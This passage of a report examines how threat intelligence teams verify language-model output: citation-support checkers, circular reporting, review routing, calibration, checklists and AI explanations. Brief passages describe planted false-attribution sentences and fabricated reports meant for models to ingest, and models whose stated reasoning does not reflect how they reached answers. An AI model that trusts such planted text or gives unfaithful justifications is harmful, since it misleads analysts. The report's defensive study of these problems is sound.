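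Checking whether the passage supports the claim requires reading both, so teams that automate this step generally use another model.

### How accurately models judge support

The best recent measurements come from outside security. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and web pages, on topics from sourdough baking to black holes. They had altered about 60 per cent of the claims, and a person reviewed every label. The pages supported the claims in 18.4 per cent of the pairs.

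The models rejected about 86 per cent of even the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the crude ones. The subtlest alterations credited a claim to the wrong person or organisation, understated it, or mixed true and false. Naming the wrong threat actor is a similar error. The models more often erred by being too strict, rejecting between 18 and 47 per cent of the claims that the page supported. Their F1 scores for recognising supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, too close to identify a best model. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy.

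Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, ten of them unsupported, and the checker catches 86 per cent of bad claims and wrongly rejects 30 per cent of good ones. It will flag about 36 claims, of which nine are real errors and 27 are false alarms, and it will miss one or two errors. The reviewer has less to read, but about three out of four flags will be wrong, and a reviewer who learns this may start dismissing them.

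Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, show how much depends on the choice of checker. They compared five on 208 scientific claims that people had labelled. Three of them cover the range:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
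| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

Goo and colleagues ran the five checkers on the same AI-written answers, and the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3 to about 18 per cent. In a closer comparison of three checkers, 60 to 80 per cent of the citations flagged by one passed another. A vendor's statement that 97 per cent of its citations are supported therefore means little unless the vendor names the checker.

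Goo and colleagues also offer a way to set a checker's threshold. The team collects *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported, has the checker score each one for support, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a tolerated miss rate of α, the threshold is the score at position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The team then flags every new citation that scores at or below the threshold. With 99 examples and a tolerated miss rate of 10 per cent, *k* is 90, and the checker catches on average at least 90 per cent of unsupported citations if new errors resemble the labelled ones.

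Goo and colleagues used easy examples, in which the cited passage came from elsewhere in the same paper, to set one threshold for flagging unsupported citations. It was meant to catch 90 per cent of them, but it caught only 37 per cent in a harder set, in which the passage was on topic but did not support the claim. Many threat intelligence errors are of this harder kind, so a security team would need to set the threshold using examples of its own past mistakes.

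### Real citations that mislead

A real and relevant source may still not fully support the claim that cites it. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that 14 models consistently gave working links to relevant pages but did worst on factual support. According to Leung and colleagues' summary of the work, factual support fell by about 42 per cent as the models' searching increased from 2 to 150 tool calls. More research can therefore make a draft look better sourced while its claims become less well supported. In threat intelligence, a small change in wording can be enough to overstate the evidence, as when "consistent with" becomes "confirms".

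Even a perfect support check would pass a claim that accurately repeats a mistaken report. Analysts usually guard against this by looking for a second source, but that source may have copied the first. This is called circular reporting, where several accounts appear to confirm one another but all come from the same original. If each of three vendors has a one-in-five chance of naming the wrong actor and they work independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, but it rises to 20 per cent if two of them copied the third.

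Scan databases have the same weakness. In 2010 the security company Kaspersky described an experiment in which it made twenty harmless files, marked ten as malicious in its own product, and uploaded all twenty to VirusTotal. Ten days later, up to fourteen other companies' products were flagging those ten files. Anyone who counted the detections would have thought that many companies had independently found the files malicious, when Kaspersky had made up the label.

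Models that search widely collect many pages on one event and may count copies of the same report as separate sources. The remedy is to trace each page to its original and count only the originals. ODNI's *IC Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) requires US intelligence agencies to make reasonable efforts to determine the original source of commercial data. According to Pangea Research, if a provider repackages someone else's data, the citation also needs to include who created the data, where it is hosted and what the provider changed. Private teams cannot always trace data this far because many vendors do not reveal their evidence.

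The source may also be fabricated. An attacker can use a language model to write a false threat report and publish it where other models will find it. In *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Janku, Xiao and Caris built VeraCTI to detect such reports. It picks out up to ten key sentences, searches the web for related articles, and looks up the indicators in outside databases. A model then uses the results to estimate the probability that the report is misleading.

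They tested it in 2025 on 150 reports, 50 of each kind:

| Kind of report | Correctly classified | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 44 of 50 | 0.90 |
| Written entirely by a model | 48 of 50 | 0.95 |
| Genuine, with altered details | 39 of 50 | 0.79 |

Wholly invented reports were the easiest to detect, though VeraCTI occasionally accepted one that cited verifiable facts and real incidents. It misclassified more than one in five of the partly altered reports, which kept most of a true story but changed a few indicators or conclusions. It also tended to reject genuine reports on threats so new that nobody else had written about them, which are often the reports a security team most needs. The researchers made the false reports themselves, so a determined attacker might produce ones that are harder to detect.

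VeraCTI's sample output shows how automated corroboration can go wrong. It lists six pages as support for a report on CVE-2023-50164, a flaw in the web software Apache Struts. Two of the pages are about a later flaw in the same software, yet each has a match score of 9 out of 10. Two others come from a single news site. The summary still describes several reputable sources as independent confirmation. The flaw is real, so the verdict is right, but the listed sources support it less than the output suggests. The model also sets the weight of each factor itself, so a reviewer cannot recompute the score.

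### Sourcing duties in US intelligence

Government analysts had to trace claims to their sources long before language models. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) binds US intelligence agencies but not private companies. Analysts must add a citation whenever a judgement or confidence level depends on a source. They should cite the "most original source" that presents the information in usable form. If a source, such as a web page, may change or disappear, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. Analysts must also describe factors that affect each source's quality, including its age, possible bias and the risk of deception. In an emergency, an agency may publish first, but it must reissue the product with full sourcing within 30 days.

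ICD 206 also has agencies remove the sourcing before they release a product to the public. A company that reads such a product cannot tell whether the government had its own evidence or relied on a vendor report that the company has already counted.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or ICD 203, sets standards for the reasoning in analytic products, which must distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, explain what causes uncertainty, and consider alternative explanations. Each agency must regularly evaluate its products against these standards.

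ODNI has since extended the rules to AI. The standard ICS 206-01, signed on 2 December 2024 according to Federal News Network, covers how analysts cite generative AI. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for traceability between AI inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives agencies some discretion. It also keeps staff accountable for analysis that draws on AI. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that CIA analysts are still experimenting with how to validate and cite AI output.

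For grading sources, many analysts use the Admiralty system, which began in British naval intelligence. It gives the source a letter and the information a number:

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
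| F: reliability unknown | 6: truth cannot be judged |

Analysts grade the source's reliability with a letter and the information's credibility with a number. They assign the two separately because a good source can pass on a rumour (B4) and an unknown one can be right (F1). Circular reporting makes information seem more credible than it is, since a 1 requires confirmation from independent sources. When a model summarises a document, the grade should go to the document, so a fluent summary of an E5 report is still E5. STIX can convert the number into its confidence score, with 1 becoming 90 out of 100 and 4 becoming 30, but it has no standard field for the letter.

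SC Media, a security trade publication, argues that generated reports follow these standards only in form. When a person wrote "we assess with moderate confidence", a reviewer could ask which source supported the judgement and what else the writer had considered. A model produces the same phrase whether or not any evidence or reasoning supports it. A bibliography does not help, because it does not link sources to particular judgements. SC Media therefore calls for, at minimum, a source for each claim, a stated basis for each confidence level, and a mark that separates retrieved information from inference. It would also have producers log the alternatives they considered, but concedes that a reader cannot tell from the log whether the producers weighed them honestly.

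The argument about bibliographies is persuasive, though SC Media does not measure how often generated reports lack such records. Human analysts can also fall short, and *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, warns that their tradecraft standards can become "performative". Software may keep a better record than a person would, since it can save every query and passage automatically, but a generated report has no author who remembers having doubts.

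### Lineage records for the three claims

The invented case from the opening section involved a false file hash, an overstated attribution and a campaign link based on one shared address. The table omits the retrieval details, model and prompt because they are the same for all three claims.

| Field | (a) File hash | (b) Actor | (c) Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The string is the hash of a malicious file | Actor A did this | The incident belongs to campaign C |
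| Source | Vendor report | Vendor report | Incident record and vendor report |
| Exact passage | "fixed in commit", then the string | "activity overlaps with Actor A" | A log line and a list entry with the same address |
| Transformation steps | Extract string, label it a hash | Summarise paragraph | Match addresses, infer a common operation |
| Quoted or inferred | String quoted, type inferred | Inferred | Inferred |

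Claim (a) passes the first two checks because the report exists and contains the string. VirusTotal has no record of the string, which neither confirms nor refutes the claim. But the word "commit" now appears next to the claim, so a reviewer who knows the term can reject the claim in a few seconds.

Claim (b) also has a real source, and the passage names Actor A, so only the support check can catch the error. A lenient checker may well let it through. A reviewer who sees the two wordings side by side should notice the difference and can restore "overlaps with" instead of deleting the claim.

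Every entry in the record for claim (c) is accurate. The address appears in both documents, and an outside database may list it as malicious because of another customer on the same server. But the inference also assumes that only the attackers were using the address, which neither document states. Under ICD 203, analysts should explicitly state any assumption their argument depends on. If the team records this assumption as a separate claim, its source field will be empty, and the reviewer will know to find out who else rents space on that server.

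## Choosing which outputs need a second analyst

A reviewer can reject a false hash in a few seconds, but finding out who else rents space on a shared server can take hours. A team that spent hours on every output would publish very little, so teams need a rule for which outputs they can release automatically, which need one reviewer, and which need two.

### Criteria and a sample scheme

Three criteria depend on how the team will use the output: how much harm an error would do, whether the team could reverse it, and who will receive the output. A wrong technique label in the team's own database does little damage and takes a minute to correct. If the team sends the same label to customers, they may load it into their own tools, where it is harder to correct. A false public accusation can do lasting damage because nobody can fully take it back.

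Three more criteria depend on the output itself. Novel threats and claims with weak lineage, such as an inference from one shared address, need extra scrutiny. The last criterion is the model's confidence.

A sensible rule is to base the minimum number of reviewers on how the output will be used. Teams can add a reviewer when the output is novel, hard to trace to its sources or low in confidence, but high confidence is never a reason to remove one, because a false accusation does the same harm at any confidence level.

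The table applies this rule. It is a recommendation and does not describe any one company's practice.

| Output and its use | If it is wrong | Can the team undo it? | Minimum review | Reasons for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash for internal alerts, present in the source and in a malware database | A wasted search or false alarm | Yes, in minutes | Automatic, with random sampling | No outside record |
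| Domain or IP address for automatic blocking | Legitimate traffic stops | Yes, after some disruption | One analyst | Shared hosting, or release to other organisations |
| ATT&CK technique in an internal report | Defenders prepare for the wrong behaviour | Yes | One analyst | Spending decisions that depend on it |
| Campaign link for internal tracking | Investigators merge unrelated cases | Mostly, unless later work builds on it | One analyst | A single shared indicator, or publication |
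| Internal attribution | Defenders guard the wrong systems | Partly | Two analysts | Conflicting sources |
| Public attribution | A false accusation, perhaps retaliation | No | Two analysts and a review board | Already at the maximum |

In the invented case, the commit ID has no record in a malware database, so it goes to an analyst. The link to the campaign is based on only one address, so it needs two analysts even for internal use.

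*Risk Is Not Review Value*, a 2026 paper on language models in general, suggests considering what a reviewer could do about an error and what the review would cost, as well as risk. For example, an analyst without access to hosting records can do little to check a campaign link that depends on them. In the paper's test, with enough reviewers for 20 per cent of outputs, ranking by risk alone nearly tied with ranking by all three factors on one measure and did worse on another. A simple scheme may therefore give a team much of the benefit.

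Some outputs should be held until more evidence arrives. *When to Trust the Map* (2026), a paper on vulnerabilities in cars, sends each proposed match between a vulnerability and an attack technique to automatic approval, to an analyst, or to a holding queue for such cases. It routes every match separately, even when several concern the same vulnerability. Similarly, if a threat intelligence report contains forty hashes and one attribution, the team can release the hashes and hold the attribution.

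### Why confidence is a poor sole criterion

GPT-4o's calibration error was a reason to doubt its confidence scores, and newer models are also poorly calibrated. Qian (2026), *From Unreliable to Usable*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and the stronger GPT-6.1-Sol on extracting actors, vulnerabilities and methods of entry from 315 threat reports. The two cheaper models gave average confidence scores of about 80 to 90 out of 100, but only 5 to 32 per cent of their answers matched the labels. GPT-6.1-Sol's calibration error was between 0.63 and 0.94. More than 97 per cent of the cheaper models' scores fell between 80 and 100, so a rule that released everything above 80 would have released nearly all their answers.

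The scoring was strict because the labels included only each campaign's main actors, vulnerabilities and methods. About two-thirds of the models' wrong answers were background mentions, such as a group the report named only for comparison, and very few were invented. Including such a group is still a serious error for attribution.

Repeating the extraction gives a more useful signal. Qian ran each extraction five times and counted how often each item came back. For vulnerabilities, this cut the calibration error to between 0.16 and 0.21. In a simulation, an analyst who reviewed the 20 per cent of vulnerabilities that came back most often would have seen 96 per cent of the correct ones. The same ranking failed for actors, where 11 of the first 13 names were errors. Qian therefore recommends that a person always review the highest-ranked actors.

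Even a consistent answer can be false. Qian added a sentence blaming the wrong organisation to reports, and the two cheaper models accepted the false claim in 73 and 96 per cent of 45 cases, with high confidence. Anyone who can publish a misleading blog post could try this, and a confidence threshold would not stop it.

### Setting a threshold from labelled outputs

A threshold can still help with low-risk outputs if the team sets it from its own results. Suppose analysts label 500 extracted indicators without seeing the model's confidence, and find 60 wrong:

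| Confidence | Indicators | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.90 or more | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| 0.80 or more | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Any | 500 | 60 | 12% |

A team that tolerates a 2 per cent error rate would choose a threshold of 0.90. It would release 300 indicators automatically and send the other 200, which contain 54 of the 60 errors, to a reviewer. But the six errors among the released indicators are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be 4 per cent. Even 150 outputs with no errors would only just show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 2 per cent. The team should also test the threshold on fresh outputs, since it chose the value that looked best on the old ones.

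Each type of output needs its own threshold, and a new model, prompt or kind of source requires a new round of labelling. When Qian moved to 30 newer reports, ranking by confidence still helped, but the old thresholds no longer fitted.

### Why released outputs need random checks

If analysts see only the outputs that fall below the threshold, they never find out how many errors lie above it. Checking a random sample of released outputs lets them estimate that number. Suppose a team releases 100 indicators a day and checks five at random. If a software update raises the error rate to 10 per cent, one day's sample has a 41 per cent chance of including an error, and five days' samples together have a 93 per cent chance. The checks will miss most individual mistakes but will probably reveal the problem within a week.

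*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways to choose which AI answers to financial questions should be reviewed. With enough reviewers for 20 per cent of answers, methods that relied on the models' outputs caught only 7 to 25 per cent of the models' confident errors, while choosing answers at random would catch about 20 per cent. Probes of the models' internal activity caught 26 to 40 per cent, but a team that buys access to a model through a vendor often cannot use them.

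*AI Decision Review Guidelines*, a template for security teams, recommends daily random checks of alerts that an AI system closed and alerts that it passed to people. It also recommends a weekly review of one theme, such as a type of alert, and a full review after any significant incident involving the system. The template covers alerts, but a threat intelligence team could use the same schedule for extracted indicators and for articles that a model rejected at triage.

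### Overrides and escalation

The same template has analysts log each override, in which a person replaces the system's answer. The entry includes the original decision and confidence, the corrected outcome, the reason, the context the system lacked, and the analyst's name. The team can then calculate how often reviewers reverse automatic decisions. If the rate falls, the model may have improved, or reviewers may have stopped disagreeing with it. Having someone recheck a few approved outputs from scratch can help the team tell which.

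Xu, Gondal and colleagues (2026), in *Seek and You Shall SOC*, describe a working system of this sort at a security company that looks for scams impersonating its clients. Analysts maintain a reference database of official phone numbers, domains and brand names. When the model's answer conflicts with the database, the software blends two scores:

final score = (1 − *a*) × model's score + *a* × corrected score

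The database correction's weight, *a*, rises from 0 towards 1 as the conflict grows, and the system logs an override when *a* exceeds 0.5. For example, if a message gets a scam score of 0.2 from the model and 0.9 from the database correction, and *a* is 0.8, the final score is 0.76. Managers set a limit on false alarms, and the team fits the weighting on labelled cases within that limit. Analysts review cases that remain ambiguous.

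A second person must approve any change to the database that could alter a decision. This uses the second reviewer's time efficiently, because one wrong entry could affect thousands of outputs. Threat intelligence teams could apply the same rule to alias lists and to lists of addresses that are safe to ignore.

Average triage time fell by about 36 per cent after one company introduced the system, according to its logs. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. Xu and colleagues also left about 15 per cent of cases out of their accuracy scores because the right answer was unclear, and those are the cases where a reviewer matters most.

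### The arithmetic of review time

If a team reviews 200 outputs a day and spends six minutes on each, the first review takes 20 hours. A second review of 10% of them adds two hours. If each analyst can manage six hours of careful review a day, the team needs four analysts for this work.

Now volume triples to 600 outputs and the team stays the same size. It has to fit 600 first reviews and 60 second reviews into 22 hours, which leaves two minutes for each. The team can still report that it reviewed everything, but two minutes may not be enough to open the source and read the passage.

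If the team keeps to six minutes per review, it has time for 220 reviews. Assigning two reviewers to 60 outputs uses 120 of those reviews. The other 100 could cover 82 outputs with one reviewer and 18 random checks. The remaining 458 outputs, about three-quarters of the total, would be released automatically. If many of those are domains to block or technique labels for customers, the team needs more analysts or fewer outputs.

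Six minutes is also an average over very different tasks. If a second review of an attribution takes half an hour, 20 such reviews a day add ten hours of work instead of two.

### How vendors handle attribution

Mandiant, a threat intelligence company, had a similar workload problem before chatbots arrived. Its analysts put related traces of an intrusion into an "uncategorised" cluster with a UNC number. They merge the cluster into an existing group if they can prove the link, or name it as a new group once they understand how it operates and who it works for. Berninger (2019) reports in *Going ATOMIC* that the company had collected thousands of clusters and that comparing them by hand had become a bottleneck.

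Mandiant built a statistical model that suggests which clusters to merge. It multiplies a feature's share of a cluster's records by the logarithm of the feature's rarity across all groups, so features that are common in one cluster and rare elsewhere get the most weight. A malware family that makes up a fifth of a cluster's malware records and appears in one group out of 100 scores 0.2 × ln(100), or 0.92. If 90 groups used it, the score would be 0.02. The model then compares the clusters' scores, and analysts decide whether to merge them. Berninger credits the model with helping to find or justify dozens of merges.

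Provisional names also let a team publish before it has finished the attribution. Shortly after the 2020 attack on customers of the software company SolarWinds, Mandiant released details of the actor under the provisional name UNC2452, a cluster it merged into APT29 many months later. Collier and Ronis (2023), in *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*, warn that too strict a standard for merging clusters leaves defenders without timely information. They recommend more rigorous techniques for judgements with serious implications or poor data. They also distinguish confidence from specificity, since a team may be sure that a Russian state sponsor was involved but unsure which group did the work. Reviewers could approve the broader claim and hold back the narrower one.

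Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* explains how the company labels its confidence in an attribution. "Confirmed" means full confidence, "Suspected" means moderate or high confidence, and "Possible Association" means low confidence, sometimes based on a single overlap. Customers can choose to see only confirmed activity. Google replaced many of its older group names in July 2026, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) keeps UNC numbers for early investigations.

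Microsoft calls a developing group "Storm" followed by a four-digit number until it has high confidence about the actor's origin or identity. It then gives the group a permanent name or merges it with an existing group. Storm-0558, for example, became Antique Typhoon.

Unit 42 can take years to attribute activity to a named group. It first wrote about the Bookworm malware in 2015, assigned that activity to a cluster in 2023, and finished linking it to the group Stately Taurus in 2025. Unit 42 names a group only after it has several pieces of evidence about each of four things: the adversary, its capabilities, its infrastructure and its victims. It can move faster when a major incident produces a lot of good data. Its review board also looks for lines of investigation that the analysts missed.

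Like Unit 42, TrendAI uses provisional names and a review board. Unit 42's analysts can adjust the default evidence scores to reflect what they know about a case, whereas TrendAI keeps its scores fixed and raises confidence only as evidence accumulates and alternative explanations fail. Fixed scores may be safer when a model drafts the justification, because a well-written argument can't raise a weak indicator's score.

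These procedures differ in age and in whether they explicitly cover AI output:

| Practice | Date | Explicitly covers language-model output? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant's UNC clusters | In use by 2019 | No |
| Microsoft's Storm names | April 2023, replacing earlier "DEV" names | No |
| Unit 42's framework | July 2025 | No |
| TrendAI's framework | 2026 | No |
| HUMAN Security's review rule | Described in November 2026 | Yes |

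Only Mandiant's attribution procedure clearly predates the spread of chatbots. The others are recent, but they are meant for evidence and judgements in general. A team can apply them to a model's claims, although none includes steps for checking a prompt or a generated summary.

HUMAN Security, which investigates online fraud, uses AI to summarise data and extract indicators, but its team shares nothing until a person has confirmed the conclusions and considered what else the team knows. Lindsay Kaye, its vice-president of threat intelligence, describes this rule in Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*. Microsoft's drafting process, described earlier, also includes expert review before publication.

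### Reviewing everything or reviewing selectively

The case for reviewing every output is that nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong. A confidence threshold misses errors the model makes with high confidence, and an indicator that looks harmless may later be used as evidence for an attribution. Reviewing everything is also easy to explain to customers, and it makes clear that a person was responsible for each release. A team with twenty outputs a day could need more effort to design a sorting system than to read them all.

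At higher volumes, reviewing every output means analysts spend as much time on low-risk outputs as on high-risk ones. A hash that software has already matched to its source and to a malware record gets the same two minutes as an accusation against a government. Review also delays action, and blocking a domain is most useful while the attackers are still using it. The case for selective review is strongest for outputs that software can test and the team can quickly withdraw.

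A team can also reduce analysts' workload by leaving fewer decisions to the model. *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (2026) proposes a design for critical infrastructure in which ordinary software converts malware test results into STIX. The model only summarises evidence that already has a confidence rating, and an analyst approves the result before anyone acts on it. The analyst still has to check the summary, but the model does not choose the indicators.

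For most teams, it is probably better to have a second analyst review everything that leaves the organisation and only some of what stays inside. HUMAN Security's rule already depends on whether an output will be shared. If the analysts can't keep up, the team should delay or drop some external reports before it cuts the review time for each one.

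## Checklists and explanations for the reviewer

A checklist gives an analyst specific questions to answer about each claim in a model's draft. Without one, an analyst who may have six minutes per claim can be tempted to spend them deciding whether it sounds right. The two checklists below are recommendations that draw on published templates and vendors' rules. The reviewer writes a short answer to each question instead of ticking a box, so that a colleague can later see what the reviewer looked at.

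### A checklist for an attribution

| Question | What the answer needs |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim about? | One event, campaign, group, online persona or sponsor |
| What did someone observe? | Facts only: files, addresses, log entries, who the victims were |
| What did someone infer? | Each inference on its own line, and whether the source, the model or an analyst made it |
| Which source supports each step? | The exact passage or log line, from the lineage record |
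| Are the sources independent? | The number of original reports, leaving out copies |
| What else would explain the evidence? | At least one rival explanation that could really be true |
| Which evidence contradicts the claim? | The evidence, or "none found" and where the reviewer looked |
| What would refute the claim? | A finding that would make the team withdraw it, and whether anyone has looked for it |
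| Does the confidence wording fit? | The source's own hedges, and a confidence level that meets the team's definition |

The first question matters because "who did it" can mean several things. Suppose an online persona boasts on social media of carrying out an attack. *Attribution Methodology*, a practitioner's template, treats the boast as a reported claim. Linking the attack to the persona, linking it to a known group and linking it to a government are separate judgements, and each needs its own evidence.

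The Olympic Destroyer malware shows why reviewers should look for rival explanations. It hit the 2018 Winter Olympics in PyeongChang and carried a forged header that imitated the work of North Korea's Lazarus Group. Zeltser recounts in *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* that early analysis pointed to North Korea. Kaspersky researchers then uncovered the deception, and a US indictment later named six Russian military intelligence officers. A reviewer who had checked only whether the header matched Lazarus would have approved the wrong attribution.

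Reviewers will probably find the question about refutation the hardest. If nobody can think of a finding that would make the team withdraw a claim, the claim is too vague to approve.

### A shorter checklist for an indicator

| Question | A mistake it can catch |
|---|---|
| Does the source contain this exact string? | A domain cut in half at a line break |
| What does the surrounding text call it? | A file named "do.zip" taken for a website |
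| Is it malicious, or does the report mention it for another reason? | The address of the vendor that wrote the report |
| Who else uses it, and is it still current? | A server with many unrelated customers |
| What will the team do with it? | A block on a hacked company's whole domain when one page was malicious |

Several of these mistakes come from *Revealing the True Indicators*, in which Froudakis, Avgetidis and colleagues tested IoC Searcher, a tool that finds indicators by their text patterns, on ten threat reports with 517 real indicators. It missed nine and returned 126 false ones, including 52 harmless items such as github.com. The sharing platform AlienVault had 64 false entries for the same reports, most of which did not appear in the reports. Many were other hashes that someone had inferred for the same files. These may be useful, but a reviewer cannot confirm them from the report.

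The fourth question follows Unit 42, whose analysts look at how rare an indicator is and how quickly it goes out of date.

### How published templates compare

Published templates cover much of the same ground. They are examples of what practitioners do or recommend, which is not evidence that it works.

*CTI Analyst Field Manual*, an online guide, has analysts label each statement as observed, reported, assessed or inferred. The "reported" label is useful for model output. When a model summarises a vendor's article, the vendor may have observed the malware directly, but the team has only the vendor's account. *Sherman Kent for CTI*, on the same site, has a field for what would change the judgement and another for the decision it affects. A reviewer might well add the decision field to the checklist above, since a claim that affects no decision is hardly worth half an hour of review.

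Two templates deal with AI directly. *AI Quality Gates* sets out seven steps, from checking whether anyone has put sensitive data into a public tool to recording the reviewer and the decision. In its sample case, which closely resembles claim (b) from the invented case, an AI summary states that a source attributes an operation to a sponsor. The reviewer opens the source and finds only cautious language, so the team weakens the claim. Feedly's *Responsible AI Integration Guidelines for CTI Teams* requires analysts to read primary sources before finalising an assessment. It also states that "model verification is not equivalent to analytic approval", so a second model's agreement does not replace a person's approval.

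Many of the published questions have yes-or-no answers, such as "Are alternatives documented?" A reviewer can answer yes if the draft has any text under a heading called "Alternatives." Most of these templates also include a form to fill in, which is probably more useful than the questions because an empty field is obvious.

### Three things called an explanation

To fill in the checklist, a reviewer will often rely on an explanation that came with the model's answer. The word covers three different things:

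- **Stated reasoning** is text in which the model gives reasons for its answer. It can be a working-out that the model writes before answering or a justification that it writes afterwards.
- **Cited evidence** is a passage or log line from the source. The reviewer can open it and check it.
- **Importance scores** estimate how much each part of the input affected the answer. One common method, LIME, removes words from the text and measures how the answer changes. Software often displays the result as highlighted words.

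Importance scores could help reviewers find hedges that the model has missed. If removing "overlaps with" from a vendor's sentence doesn't change the model's answer, the model probably didn't account for the hedge. But a high score shows only that a word influenced the answer, possibly in the wrong way.

A model's stated reasoning may not be a record of how it reached its answer, even if it reads like one. A justification written afterwards only has to fit the answer. An experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) happens to illustrate this. DeepSeek R1 answered exam questions, and DeepSeek V3 wrote arguments for those answers. V3 could not see how R1 had worked, but it could still write a justification for every answer, including the wrong ones.

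Reasoning that a model writes before its answer may also be unreliable, though it seems safer than an explanation written afterwards. Palod and colleagues cite research in which models reached correct answers after intermediate text that made no sense to a reader. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of this text, which may itself be unreliable. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, report the same limitation in software security, where earlier researchers found that models judged vulnerable code correctly but gave reasons that were invented or could not be checked.

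A reviewer should therefore read the AI's stated reasoning as an argument for its answer. The argument may be good, and it can help the reviewer find the right passage, but the reviewer still has to check that passage.

### LANCE and PRISM

The most direct test of explained labels in threat intelligence is the study by Froudakis and colleagues, which first appeared under the title *Uncovering Reliable Indicators* (2025). They built a labelling system called LANCE, which works as follows:

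1. IoC Searcher collects every string in a report that looks like an address, domain, web link or file hash.
2. The software cuts the report into segments of about 8,000 characters. Each segment overlaps the next by half, so that no string loses its context at a cut.
3. GPT-4o labels each string in a segment as an indicator or not, and writes a justification.
4. If a string appears in several segments, the software combines the labels by a vote.
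5. An analyst sees the report with the strings highlighted in red or green, reads the justifications, and accepts or changes each label.

Five junior analysts, all doctoral students in cybersecurity, worked through 50 reports, with two analysts on each report. For 25 reports they saw the strings but none of LANCE's labels. For the other 25 they saw the labels and justifications. If the two analysts and LANCE disagreed about any string, a senior analyst with seven years' experience relabelled the whole report. The result is PRISM, a public dataset of 1,774 labelled strings, of which 1,401 are real indicators. (The abstract gives the total as 1,791.)

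Analysts spent 43 per cent less time on a report when they could see LANCE's output. Their overall F1 score was 0.97 both with and without it, so working faster apparently did not make them less accurate overall. According to the paper's summary, the output also improved precision, but the paper's chart shows overall precision of 0.97 without it and 0.95 with it.

The results for domains are less reassuring:

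| Domains only | Labels hidden | Labels visible |
|---|---|---|
| Share on which the two analysts agreed | 88% | 98% |
| Analysts' precision | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| LANCE's precision | 0.96 | 0.77 |

When the labels were visible, the analysts agreed with each other far more often but were right less often. Their precision was almost the same as LANCE's. Automation bias could explain these results, but so could a harder set of reports, which is the explanation Froudakis and colleagues prefer. The guided half of the reports contained more legitimate websites that attackers had taken over. The senior analyst counted the malicious page on such a site as an indicator but not the site's domain, while LANCE counted both. Either choice can be right, depending on whether the team wants to block traffic or track an attacker over years.

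The study did not test whether the justifications made reviewers accept wrong labels. No group saw labels without justifications, the two halves used different reports, and nobody counted the wrong labels that analysts accepted. Only nine of the 25 guided reports reached the senior analyst. In the other 16, any LANCE mistake that both analysts accepted would have gone into PRISM as a correct answer.

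The justifications did expose one kind of error. LANCE sometimes marked a domain that began with "www." as harmless but described it as malicious in the justification. An analyst could see the contradiction and fix the label by reading the justification, but not by looking only at the colour.

### When explanations help and when they persuade

Experiments outside threat intelligence have measured over-reliance directly, usually as the share of wrong AI answers that people accept. Their results differ, and much of the difference seems to come from how easily people could use the explanation to check the answer.

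In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answer questions from a law school entrance test. Each condition had about 100 people. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for people who also saw the most important words highlighted. For the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, which improved their accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong.

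Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the likely benefit. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. They tested the idea by having 340 people solve mazes. An AI that was right 80 per cent of the time suggested one of four exits, and some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze.

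Highlighting the route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the largest ones, which took real effort to solve. In a second study, people saw the same route as written directions ("left, up, right") that they had to trace themselves. These directions worked no better than no explanation.

For threat intelligence, this favours a quoted passage next to the claim over a paragraph of reasoning. A reviewer who sees the words "fixed in commit" beside a supposed file hash can spot the mistake, as with the highlighted route. In the mazes, though, the AI's wrong routes always went through a wall, so anyone who followed them could see the error. The error in a wrong attribution may not be so visible. In claim (c) of the invented case it was not, because it lay in an unstated assumption.

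Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal. A simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time helped them. Some of the 199 participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

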